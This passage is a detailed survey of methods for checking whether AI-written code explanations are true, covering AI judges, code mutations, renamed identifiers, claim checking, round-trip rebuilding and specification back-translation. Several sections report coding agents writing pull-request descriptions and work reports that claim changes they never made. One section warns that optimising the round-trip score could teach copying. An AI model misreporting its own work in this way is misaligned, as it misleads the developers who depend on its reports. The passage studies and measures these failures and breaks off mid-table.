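*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of AI judges, describes them as particularly well suited to grading code summaries. Much of the evidence comes from comparing judges' grades with human ratings. Crupi and colleagues collected 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, some written by developers and some by five models, and had three people rate each one. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge of the five models. Two smaller models gave almost every summary a 4 for content adequacy.

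He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed these ratings and added more recent judges. They also calculated how well a person does at the same task, by comparing each rater with the median of the other two. The table gives the agreement on content adequacy, again on Krippendorff's alpha:

| Rater | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| One person, against the other two | 0.84 | 0.75 |
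| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Overall, the newer models were no closer to the human ratings than GPT-4-turbo, a much older model. They aren't necessarily worse judges, since a stronger model might notice errors that the raters missed. Measuring agreement doesn't show whether the model or the raters were right.

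Some comparisons make AI judges look better than people. On the few summaries where all three human raters gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo's scores agreed with the raters' median far better than the raters agreed with one another. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo. The apparent advantage can therefore come from selecting summaries on which the raters disagree.

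Correlation can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people. Farjana and colleagues describe a study that found correlations of 0.59 to 0.84 between judges and people, and concluded that judges can match human accuracy at a fraction of the cost. But a judge that scored every summary one point too high would still correlate perfectly with people. Such a judge may be good enough for ranking translators, but not for deciding whether a particular explanation deserves a 4.

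### Whether judges favour their own writing

A judge might give higher grades to text that it wrote itself. Crupi and colleagues found no sign of this when GPT-4-turbo graded summaries. For content adequacy on the Java functions, it graded its own summaries 0.13 points above the human ratings and the weakest model's 0.63 points above. However, people had given GPT-4-turbo's summaries 4.68 out of 5, so it could not have overrated them by more than 0.32, and the test could not have revealed a larger bias.

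In *TREAT*, GPT-4o's own summaries scored 87.7%, well behind the leaders. Gao and colleagues still warn that a judge may favour models from its own family, which matters because OpenAI makes both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The results don't show a general preference for OpenAI models, since GPT-4.1 scored only 80.2%. A simple precaution is to use judges from two or more companies and see whether the ranking changes.

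### Whether a translator's confidence predicts quality

The probabilities that a translator gives to the words it writes can measure its confidence. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, multiplied the probabilities together and took the nth root for n words, to correct for length. If the words in "returns the average age" had probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the confidence would be about 0.89.

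A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the summaries with a confidence of 0.8 are good. Virk and colleagues counted a summary as good if it was similar enough to the developer's, with a threshold based on the ratings from Haque and colleagues. By this standard, three older models succeeded on 13% to 26% of Java and Python functions. Their raw confidence was poorly calibrated, differing from the success rate by 31 to 68 percentage points on average.

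The team then adjusted the confidence with a simple curve, fitted to summaries from other projects with known outcomes. The average error fell to between 1 and 3 points. But always giving the average success rate would also produce a low error, without helping anyone tell which summaries are good. Virk and colleagues therefore also measured how much the confidence improved on this baseline. On a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 is perfect prediction, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.11. Germany's weather service requires at least 0.05 for a good weather forecast, so the adjusted confidence is somewhat useful.

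But it predicts similarity to a developer's comment, not truth. Virk and colleagues discuss one summary that contained nothing false but was unlike the developer's because it left out information the developer had included. The opposite could happen with `average_age`. A model could be confident in the usual false description, and the comparison with the developer's comment would count it as a success.

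### Choosing a score

BLEU takes so little compute that it can be run on tens of thousands of summaries, and anyone with the same texts and the same version gets the same result. It helps spot large differences, such as when a translator writes one line where a project needs a full docstring. CodeT5's improvement on the long docstrings in *CodeExp* was one such difference. Embedding scores are also repeatable if everyone uses the same network, and Haque and colleagues recommend reporting one alongside BLEU.

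AI judges are most useful when there is no reference explanation, as is usual for undocumented code. They can also apply a specific criterion, such as whether the explanation mentions every condition. But their grades depend on the model and the prompt, so it is worth having people grade a sample first and comparing the judge's grades with theirs on each criterion separately. GPT-5.5 agreed moderately with people on the content adequacy of Java summaries, but no better than chance on their conciseness. He et al. recommend leaving summaries that people disagree about to human reviewers.

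### Why a high score does not show that an explanation is true

None of these methods runs the program. BLEU and embedding scores compare the explanation with a human's text, so they would stay the same if someone replaced the function with a different one. An AI judge has the code but must work out what it does by reading it.

Crupi and colleagues tested this ability by asking GPT-4-turbo whether functions did what their descriptions required and comparing its answers with test results. The model approved half of the Java functions that failed their tests. When the team rewrote correct Java functions without changing what they did, the model rejected 21% of the rewritten versions, although it had accepted the originals. Newer models are probably better at this, but they can still make mistakes that a test would catch.

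A score that matched human ratings more closely would not solve the problem either. The programmers in the study by Haque and colleagues spent about a minute on each method, so a score that predicted their ratings perfectly would measure what a reader believes after a minute with the code, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility.

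## Changing the code to see whether the explanation changes

If a translator bases its explanation on what a program does, then changing what the program does should change the explanation. Software testers have long used this idea to check their own tests. They put a small deliberate fault, called a mutation, into a working program and see whether any test fails. Khatib and colleagues applied it to explanations in four steps:

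1. Ask a language model to explain the program.
2. Make a small edit that changes what the program does.
3. Ask for an explanation of the edited program in a fresh session, so the model can't copy its earlier answer.
4. Compare the two explanations and see whether they reveal the edit.

The test doesn't need a reference summary, because two programs that behave differently can't share an exact description. If a network gives both the same explanation, that explanation is either false of at least one of them or too vague to tell them apart. Passing the test doesn't prove that the explanations are true, since they can differ and both be false.

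Khatib and colleagues used three kinds of edit. They changed a value, changed an operator that affects a decision or calculation, or removed, repeated or moved a statement. Here is one edit of each kind in `average_age`:

| Edit | Result for 10, 20, 30 | Exact description |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.7 | the sum of all ages over 17, divided by the number of people |
| value: 17 becomes 21 | 10 | the sum of all ages over 21, divided by the number of people |
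| decision: `>` becomes `<` | 3.3 | the sum of all ages under 17, divided by the number of people |
| statement: the age condition goes | 20 | the average age |

A translator that describes all four versions as "the average age" fails every comparison with the original, although its description happens to be true of the last version.

Some edits don't change the code's behaviour. With ages in whole years, replacing `age > 17` with `age >= 18` never changes the result, so a good explanation can stay the same. Anyone who runs this test should first find an input on which the original and edited code give different results.

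### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

In their first experiment, Khatib and colleagues created 12 Python programs with GPT-4's help and made 324 edits to them, 81 at each of four levels of complexity. They then gave GPT-4 every version with the same prompt, "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." Two of the researchers separately judged whether the explanations revealed each edit, and they agreed in 96.6% of cases.

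| Type of program | Edits that GPT-4's explanations revealed |
|---|---|
| One function | 76.5% |
| One class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, with parts running at the same time | 17.3% |

Explanations revealed the edit less often in longer programs. The median program had 60 lines when the explanation revealed the edit and 116 when it didn't. This may be partly because an explanation of a long program has to leave out more lines, and the edited line may be one of them. The kind of edit and its position in the program made no clear difference overall.

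The second experiment used 50 programs that people had written for a set of programming problems. The authors of that set had avoided public sources, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each program received one edit of each kind, and this time the researchers also tested GPT-5.2:

| Kind of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
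| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Most of these programs were single functions, but GPT-4 did much worse on them than on the single functions in the first experiment. GPT-4 had helped write the earlier functions, which may have made them easier for it to explain.

GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-4 is large, but it took about 25 months, not the 14 that Khatib and colleagues report. They count from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to a January 2025 release of GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, 2025.

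In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 revealed the edit, it also called the result a mistake, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". A reviewer would find that more useful than a neutral description. The edits may also have been easier to notice in this test because the programs mostly follow standard algorithms, so an edit breaks a pattern the model knows well. A company's own rule about which customers get a discount has no standard version, so a wrong number in it would be harder to notice.

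### Vague and false explanations

GPT-4 failed in two ways. In an example of the more serious one, it still described the heap function `get_min` as returning the smallest element, although the edited version returns 9 for the heap 2, 5, 9.

GPT-4 made similar mistakes with other well-known algorithms. In a hash table, a structure for looking up stored items quickly, the code divided the number of items by the capacity to see how full the table was. The researchers changed the division to multiplication. With 8 items and room for 16, the result went from 0.5 to 128, but GPT-4 still wrote "size divided by capacity". When they removed a line that moved a counter forward in a sorting program, GPT-4 still described the counter as moving.

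Other explanations were true but too vague. One function searched a network for the root of a group and returned it. After the edit, it found the root but returned nothing, which would cause an error elsewhere in the program. GPT-4 correctly explained how both versions recognize a root, but neither explanation mentioned what the function returned.

The study counts both vague and false explanations as misses, but they need different remedies. A prompt that asks for every condition and return value would probably prevent many of the vague ones, but it would do less for explanations that are already detailed and wrong. Anyone who repeats the test should count the two separately, because a false explanation, unlike a vague one, gives the reader no reason to check the code.

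The scores can also be too generous. An explanation passes if a comparison reveals the edit, even if other statements in it are false. Khatib and colleagues note that both models often mentioned the edited detail but still described the function as if it worked as intended. The researchers also knew what the edit was and had two explanations to compare, whereas a developer normally has only one and doesn't know where to look.

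The 85.3% is best read as GPT-5.2's result under favourable conditions. The programs were short, and the team did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs where GPT-4 had done worst. They tried only one prompt, and only one researcher judged the explanations in the second experiment. GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model anyone has tested this way, although it is now a year old. The models of late 2026 probably do better on short functions, but their performance on large programs is unknown.

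A team can answer this for its own code without waiting for a new study. Khatib and colleagues suggest using edits from a project's history, such as past bug fixes. Undoing a fix brings back a real mistake, and the record of the fix usually includes an explanation of what was wrong.

### Changing the names and keeping the behaviour

The reverse test changes something that doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For example, renaming `average_age` to `largest_payment` and `ages` to `payments` throughout the program doesn't change the numbers it returns. If the explanation then becomes "returns the largest payment", the translator took that description from the names.

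Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, ran several tests of this kind on Python functions. They scrambled the function's name, replaced it with another function's name, or kept the name and deleted the whole body. The table gives BLEU scores for two of their models:

| Code in the prompt | CodeT5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | 17.7 | 22.4 |
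| Scrambled name | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| Another function's name | 11.3 | 21.2 |
| Real name, no body | 13.9 | 18.2 |

CodeT5 scored higher with a name and no code than with the code and a scrambled name. The far larger Llama 2 depended less on the name but still kept about four fifths of its score without the code. These scores reflect BLEU as much as the models, since a guess based on the name scores well whenever the developer's comment repeats the name.

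Results can be hard to interpret even with a better measure. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python classes and had an AI judge grade models' summaries of the code. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized one class as a game of Minesweeper when it saw the original names, but gave only a line-by-line description of updates to a grid when it didn't.

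That description could be entirely true. The judge's criteria included how well a summary captured the code's intent, and much of the evidence for that intent had been in the names. GPT-4o lost about three points on solutions to competition problems, where most names are already only a letter or two long.

Misleading names are a fairer test, because the code still contains everything needed to reject them. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave functions the names from unrelated ones. They then asked models to choose between the true description and a description of the unrelated function. The table shows how often the models chose correctly:

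| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, but misleading names made them choose wrongly about a quarter of the time. When the models wrote their own summaries, misleading names moved the wording towards the unrelated function's description, though it stayed closer to the correct one.

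Names had much less influence when a few nearby lines were enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as text or a number, in code that made the type clear. Misleading names changed their accuracy by less than three percentage points. A function's purpose is harder to work out from a few lines, which may be why names influence answers about purpose more. All these models are old, though, and GPT-5.2's results with edited code suggest that newer models rely more on the program itself.

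People rely on names too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small language models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short functions. With misleading names, the beginners' accuracy fell from 34% to 26%, and the two strongest models each lost 11 or 12 points. The most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%, but with so few students that could be chance.

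Comments and printed messages can mislead a translator in the same way. *Naturalness in Source Code Summarization. How Significant is it?* (2023) reports that earlier networks did worse when the code had no comments or meaningful names. In one of Khatib and colleagues' programs, a function printed each customer's name and balance after the label "Wallet:". They changed the function to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart but kept the label. GPT-4 still described the function as printing wallet balances.

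A practical check is to have the network explain the code twice, once as written and once with placeholder names and no comments. The second explanation will probably be worse at describing the code's purpose. But if the two explanations disagree about what the function returns, someone should run the function.

### Checking one claim at a time

Changing the code tests the translator. A reader who already has an explanation needs to know which of its statements are false. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, present a method that goes through a summary item by item:

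1. A conventional program lists the functions, variables and other named items in the code.
2. A language model lists the code items that the summary mentions.
3. The method flags any item that is in the summary but not in the code.
4. For each remaining item, it collects the sentences that mention it and asks a language model whether they describe the item correctly.
5. If the description of even one item is wrong, the whole summary counts as faulty.

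Steps 3 and 4 catch different errors. One Java method in the study, `getJobID`, takes a job's name and always returns -1, but a model described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. Step 3 can catch the mention of a database because there isn't one in the code. The code does mention a job ID, so only step 4 can show that the method never looks it up.

To test the method, eight Java experts checked 411 summaries from seven language models, often spending half an hour or more on each. They found false statements in 130 summaries (32%), but only 3% of the 9,933 items they checked contained errors. Most of a faulty summary is therefore usually true, which makes the false part easy to miss.

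With GPT-4o as the checker, the method had an F1 score of 73%, averaged over faulty and sound summaries. F1 combines how many faults a checker finds with how many of its alarms are correct. GPT-4o scored 28% when the team gave it only the code and the summary and asked for errors. Calling every summary faulty would have scored 24%, and approving them all would have scored 41%. Breaking the task into small questions clearly helped, but the method still missed many faults and raised many false alarms.

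Some of those errors come from matching names. If the code has a `PreparedStatement` and the summary calls it a "prepared statement", the method may fail to connect them. "Returns the average age" could also go unflagged because it doesn't contain the exact name `average_age`. The method checks only what a summary includes, so it can't detect a missing condition. Editing that condition in the code would reveal the omission.

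Maharaj and colleagues sorted the false statements by their apparent cause:

- **Complicated code** accounted for 52%. Long conditions and functions that call themselves were typical examples.
- **Missing knowledge** was the next largest group. One model wrongly explained when a database method would raise an error.
- **Misleading names** accounted for 13%, including `getJobID`.
- **Comments and messages** caused others. One model described the format in a commented-out line, although the code used a different one.

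The share for names seems low after the results with renamed code because these were ordinary functions, and most of their names are accurate, so a model that relies on them is usually right. The causes are also partly guesswork, since nobody can see why a model wrote a sentence, and the team found that missing knowledge and misleading names often occurred together.

Hallu-Eval, a dataset from July 2026, combines both approaches. It contains ordinary code, versions edited to provoke logical errors, and people's judgments of the resulting summaries. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, the share of summaries with false or unsupported content (hallucinations) rose from 17% on ordinary code to 97% on the edited code. The edits were meant to cause errors, so 97% isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in normal use.

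Hallu-Eval also tried to prevent the errors by having a second model guide the translator as it wrote. On another small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, this reduced the rate only from 66% to 59%. Detection worked better. A checker that examined named items, then settled doubtful cases using meaning-preserving edits, scored an F1 of 0.95 on Qwen's summaries.

The risk also depends on the kind of claim. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a system that explains malicious software from assembly code, a readable form of processor instructions. The code fully supported 97% of the system's 1,084 claims about details such as constants and loops, but 82% of its 447 claims about the software's purpose, such as its role in an attack. A separate check against the original source code found that 11 of 527 references were invented. Most of these gave a specific algorithm's name to something more generic, such as calling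 a custom calculation "CRC-32", a standard error-checking code. The statement of purpose is a sensible place to start for readers who have time to check only part of an explanation.

Newer datasets mark which words are wrong. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) describes a dataset of 18,524 answers, half of them containing errors, about code from 53 repositories. On average, a faulty answer is about 1,800 characters long and contains just under two false passages. The researchers planted the errors by changing the answers rather than the code. Planted errors also need checking, since three of the 44 that reviewers disputed turned out to match the original code.

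### Descriptions of code changes

Developers often read descriptions of a code change rather than of the whole program. A commit message records what a change does, and a review comment points out a problem with it. To write either one, a neural network must compare two versions of the code, usually without access to the rest of the program.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, checked 1,596 review comments and commit messages from three small models they had trained to write them. They found hallucinations in 43% to 47% of the review comments and 14% to 22% of the commit messages. One commit message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, when the change was for versions below 3. The rates for review comments include comments that contradict themselves or don't review anything. Comments that conflicted with the code made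 up about a quarter.

Word overlap with a reference text was again a poor measure of accuracy. The model with the highest BLEU score for review comments also had the highest rate of hallucination. Liu and colleagues tried 26 automatic measures and found that none on its own was much better than chance at detecting hallucinations. Combining several helped, but not enough to replace human checking.

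Coding agents now describe the changes they make. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. Among 432 descriptions they judged at least partly wrong, the most common fault was claiming a change the agent had not made (45%).

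The 1.7% is probably too low. It comes from a formula that compares the description's length with the size of the change, and the files and type of task the description mentions with the actual ones. When the team checked 600 pull requests by hand, the formula had found only 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions. It also doesn't check whether a sentence about the code's behaviour is true.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate with a stricter check in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports that agents had written for real developers with the records of the agents' work, and 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. These reports cover what the agent did as well as what the code does.

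The same team built a checker on GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026. They gave it the report, the full record of the agent's work and a guide to common kinds of error. It scored 93% on the averaged F1 that Maharaj and colleagues used. Without the guide, when asked only to find unfaithful claims, the model scored about 80%. GPT-4o scored 28% when asked a similar direct question, but the tasks differ, and GPT-6 Astra could consult records of commands and test results.

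Running changed code once can reveal an error that even a careful reader misses. In one conversation in the study, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. But the code skipped every block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

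## Rebuilding the program from its explanation

An explanation that contains everything a program does should be enough for someone else to write the program again. The second version may look different, but it should return the same results. Language models can write that second version in seconds, so researchers use it to test the explanation. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, describe the test in three steps:

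1. A forward model, which is the translator, describes a piece of code in ordinary language.
2. A backward model writes new code from the description, without seeing the original.
3. A computer runs both pieces of code on the same tests and compares the results.

The method needs neither a reference summary nor an AI judge, because the final comparison is between two programs. It can also score a single explanation, whereas the test with edited code needs two. Researchers have tried a similar method on neural networks, rebuilding their internal activations from explanations of them.

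### The score and the correction for guessing

Models can give a different answer each time, so the score is an average over several attempts:

```
RTC(x) = E[ sim(x', x) ]    y  = a description the forward model writes of x
                            x' = a program the backward model writes from y

       ≈ 1/(m·n) × (sum of sim(x', x) over m descriptions
                    and n rebuilt programs for each)
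```

Here x is the original code, E is the expected value, and sim measures how similarly the original and rebuilt code behave. Allamanis and colleagues mostly set sim to 1 if the rebuilt code passes all of the original's tests and 0 if it fails any. For each piece of code, they sampled three descriptions of at most 128 characters each, then one program from each description.

Suppose a forward model produced the four descriptions of `average_age`, which adds up the ages over 17 and divides by the number of people of any age. The only test uses the ages 10, 20 and 30, for which the function returns 16.7. The backward model gets the function's name and one description at a time:

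| Description: "It returns..." | Rebuilt program's likely result | sim |
|---|---|---|
| "the average age" | 20 | 0 |
| "the average age of adults" | 25 | 0 |
| "the sum of all ages over 17, divided by the number of people" | 16.7 | 1 |
| "a number" | 20, guessed from the name | 0 |

The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.25.

A backward model can sometimes write the right code without any help from the description. To correct for this, Allamanis and colleagues give it an uninformative text, such as "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the resulting score. They call the difference the forward lift:

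```
lift(x) = RTC(x) − E[ sim(x', x) ]    x' = a program the backward model writes

from the uninformative text
```

Given only the name `average_age`, the backward model would probably write an ordinary average. That program fails the test, so the lift is also 0.25. If the test used the ages 20, 30 and 40, the original and all four rebuilt programs would return 30. The score would rise to 1, but the program written without a description would pass too, so the lift would be 0. A high score with no lift can therefore be a sign that the tests are too easy.

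Even testing with the ages 10, 20 and 30 would not catch every mistake. If the description used "over 18" instead of "over 17", the rebuilt program would still return 16.7. The ages 10, 18 and 30 would reveal the mistake, because the original returns 16 for them and the rebuilt program would return 10.

Allamanis and colleagues give a real example from a Python library, the function `unique_in_window`, which goes through a list and skips items it has seen recently. When its memory is full, a few lines of code lower the count for the oldest item. Gemini Pro described those lines three times. One description left out the condition that the memory must be full, one included it, and one was wrong. Only the description that included the condition produced a program that passed the tests, so the score was 1/3. That program also removed the oldest item from memory, whereas the original lines only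 looked it up. This made no difference, because the memory drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives.

### Choosing the inputs

Tests that come with a project are convenient but often weak. Allamanis and colleagues deleted pieces of code that were run by the tests of open-source Python projects, to see whether any test result changed. For about 40% of the pieces, none did. Even an empty description of such a piece would get a perfect score, so the team left those pieces out and kept 5,961 from 58 projects.

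*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) generates the inputs automatically instead. It runs the original and rebuilt functions on each input and scores the description by the share of inputs for which the outputs are identical. A description that is right for most inputs gets partial credit, so the score still depends on the mix of inputs.

To see whether this score matches people's judgments, two of the researchers compared pairs of summaries of the same function and chose the more correct one. On the 84 pairs where they agreed, the round trip gave their preferred summary a higher score 96% of the time. Two AI judges that saw the code and the summary did much worse, with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gap may come from ties, since a judge that gave both summaries the same score counted as disagreeing. But the round trip used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model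 than either judge, so running the code seems to have helped a lot.

### How much behaviour gets lost

In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) use the faulty programs that come out of a round trip as mutations for checking software tests, so nobody has to plan the faults. They took 40 methods from five Python projects and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one and rebuild it ten times. They tried one prompt that asked for the general goal and another that asked for precise behaviour.

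In tests, the rebuilt programs behaved the same as the originals in only 0.25% of cases with the broad descriptions and 2% with the precise ones. Roughly 30% of the rebuilt programs crashed.

One of the methods, `make_comment`, turns a text into a comment by putting `#` in front of it. It adds a space after the `#` unless the text already starts with a space or one of five characters, such as `!` or `%`. The description did not specify which punctuation marks counted, so the backward model used `-`, `=` and `*`. For the text `!x`, the original returns `#!x` and the rebuilt version returns `# !x`. The description contained nothing false, but it was too vague for the model to rebuild the method correctly.

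These figures are close to a worst case. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it rebuilt each method without the surrounding code, which probably caused many of the crashes. The team also counted only rebuilt programs whose text differed from the original's, so the results exclude any exact copies. All 40 methods also contained a real bug. If the translator described what a method was meant to do, the backward model would write a corrected version, which would not match the original. Other researchers have used round trips to repair programs in this way.

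The losses are much smaller on functions from programming benchmarks, which mostly need little outside code. Dristi and Dwyer gave the backward model each function's name, inputs and imports, and most of the models they tested scored between 0.75 and 1. Their score also gives partial credit, so the two studies' numbers are not comparable. A round trip on real code will mostly measure missing context unless the backward model is given the definitions that the function depends on.

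### When the score is wrong

A forward model could get a perfect score without explaining anything by copying the code into its description, for example by reciting `average_age` line by line. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely with ordinary models, but they warn that training a model to maximise the score could naturally lead to copying. Their limit of 128 characters makes copying harder.

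Dristi and Dwyer directly measure how much a summary copies from the code. Three models each write three programs from the same summary, keeping any implementation details it mentions and choosing the rest freely. The nine programs look alike if the summary names the loops and variables, and tend to differ if it gives only the result. The abstraction score is 1 minus the programs' average similarity, and most recent models scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, often went through the code step by step and reused its words. Asking for fewer low-level details, or showing the model examples, raised the abstraction score by up to 10 percentage points and left correctness about the same. A summary that said only "a number" would also lead to nine different programs, so a high abstraction score is only a good sign if the correctness score is high too.

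**The backward model guesses.** The lift shows how common this is. Allamanis and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems whose function names, such as `is_palindrome`, give a lot away:

| Model | Rebuilt correctly from a description | Rebuilt correctly without one | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
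| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

These models are old, and current ones would score far higher in both columns. Most of Gemini Nano 2's score came from guessing, and PaLM 2-S's descriptions did not help at all. Dristi and Dwyer give the backward model the function's name but do not subtract the score it could get from the name alone, so their scores are probably too high for functions with accurate names. Some of their functions also come from HumanEval and other public benchmarks, which the backward model may have memorized in training.

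**The backward model makes a mistake.** A true and complete description gets a low score if the backward model writes bad code from it. DeepSeekCoder solved only 75.6% of the HumanEval problems even from the original human-written descriptions, which included examples of inputs and outputs. Across seven models, the round-trip score had a correlation of 0.96 with success at writing code from human descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues present that as evidence that the score is valid. It is also a reason for caution when comparing translators, because each model rebuilt code from its own descriptions, so a better score may only mean that the model writes better code.

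A fairer comparison uses the same backward model for every translator, as Dristi and Dwyer do. When they replaced Gemini with two other backward models, the correctness scores changed by only about 0.05 on average, and the ranking of the summaries stayed similar (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89). The choice of backward model therefore matters little for an average over many functions, though it can change the result for a single function.

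### Shared wrong readings

The most troubling errors occur when the two models' mistakes cancel out. Suppose the forward model describes `average_age` as "the sum of the ages 17 and over, divided by the number of people", and the backward model wrongly translates "17 and over" into `age > 17`. The rebuilt program is identical to the original, so it passes every test, even though the description wrongly includes 17-year-olds in the sum.

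In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) discuss a related problem in round trips that start from text. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas traffic and wildlife laws into formal logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver, a program that can settle questions of logic, then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If the first translation drops a condition, the English text made from it will lack that condition, and so will the second logical version. The two versions then agree even though both are wrong, so the team treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation.

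After the system had tried to repair any disagreements, about 16% of the laws that passed the solver's check still seemed to have changed in meaning. That estimate comes from a small language model, prone to error on legal text, that checked whether the original law and the English back-translation implied each other. One researcher also read 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were also faithful. A failed round trip was therefore weak evidence of a mistake in the first translation, at least in this small sample.

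Using one model to explain the code and another to rebuild it should help, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Nobody has measured how often this happens with code, where "17 and over" leaves less room for interpretation than a law does. It still makes sense to rebuild the program with a model from another company and to have a person read a few of the descriptions that pass.

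### What a successful round trip proves about code

A successful round trip shows that the two programs gave the same results on the inputs tested. If the lift is also high, the description probably contained most of what the backward model needed, but it can still contain false sentences. Suppose the exact description of `average_age` also included the claim that a census office uses the function. The backward model would not need that claim, and the rebuilt program would pass. A round trip therefore can't catch the unsupported context that Bae and colleagues often found in generated summaries.

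The test also doesn't cover properties that nobody compares, such as speed, or inputs that nobody tries, such as an empty list. It measures whether a model can use the description, but a person may misread a sentence that a model interprets correctly.

A failure can be more informative, because it comes with an input on which the two programs differ. A reader can work out by hand what the description predicts for that input:

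- If it predicts the original program's result, the backward model made a mistake.
- If it predicts a different result, the description is false.
- If it doesn't predict any particular result, the description is too vague.

The description doesn't make clear what `make_comment` does with the text `!x`, and adding the list of characters would fix that. This check takes about a minute and avoids blaming the translator for the backward model's errors.

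### Blind back-translation

The methods described so far start and end with code. A related method starts with a requirement, a sentence that says what somebody wants, and checks whether a formal specification means the same thing. This check matters because a computer can prove that code meets its specification but cannot tell whether the specification matches what the person wanted. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. *New open tool*, which announced an early version of a checker called claimcheck, calls this mismatch the "intent gap".

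*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to check whether a specification agrees with a requirement. One puts the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. The other, the judge, compares that English text with the requirement without seeing the specification. *claimcheck* splits the task because a model that saw both texts would know from the requirement what to look for. After reading "sort a list", it could mistake a specification that only mentions the order for a full account of sorting.

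One of their examples is a method called `remove_front`, written in Dafny, a language that lets programmers put a specification next to the code and have a computer prove that the two match. The requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The specification says:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The slice on the left contains every element except the last. For the array 5, 6, 7, the correct result under the requirement is 6, 7, but under the specification it is 5, 6. The first model wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The judge then reported that the requirement removes the first element and the description removes the last. This mistake is easy to miss when reading the requirement and the specification side by side, because the name `remove_front` and the shape of the formula both look correct.

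#### The benchmark

To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues built a set of 3,234 rows, each with a requirement, a specification and a label for whether the two match. The specifications are in Dafny (362 rows) and in three languages for machine-checked mathematics: Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

Researchers usually create mismatches by damaging correct pairs. A judge can then do well by noticing which pairs look edited, without understanding them. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited correct specifications without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation or the words "and true". These controls make up 1,029 of the 1,854 pairs labelled as matching. For Dafny and Lean, a computer proved that each edited version was equivalent to the original. For the other two languages, the edits follow rules of logic that hold for any statement.

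The table gives the average of the share of matching rows that a method accepts and the share of mismatched rows that it rejects. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the English texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. The hints are a list of harmless edits and common kinds of mismatch. The claimcheck judge also receives this list.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
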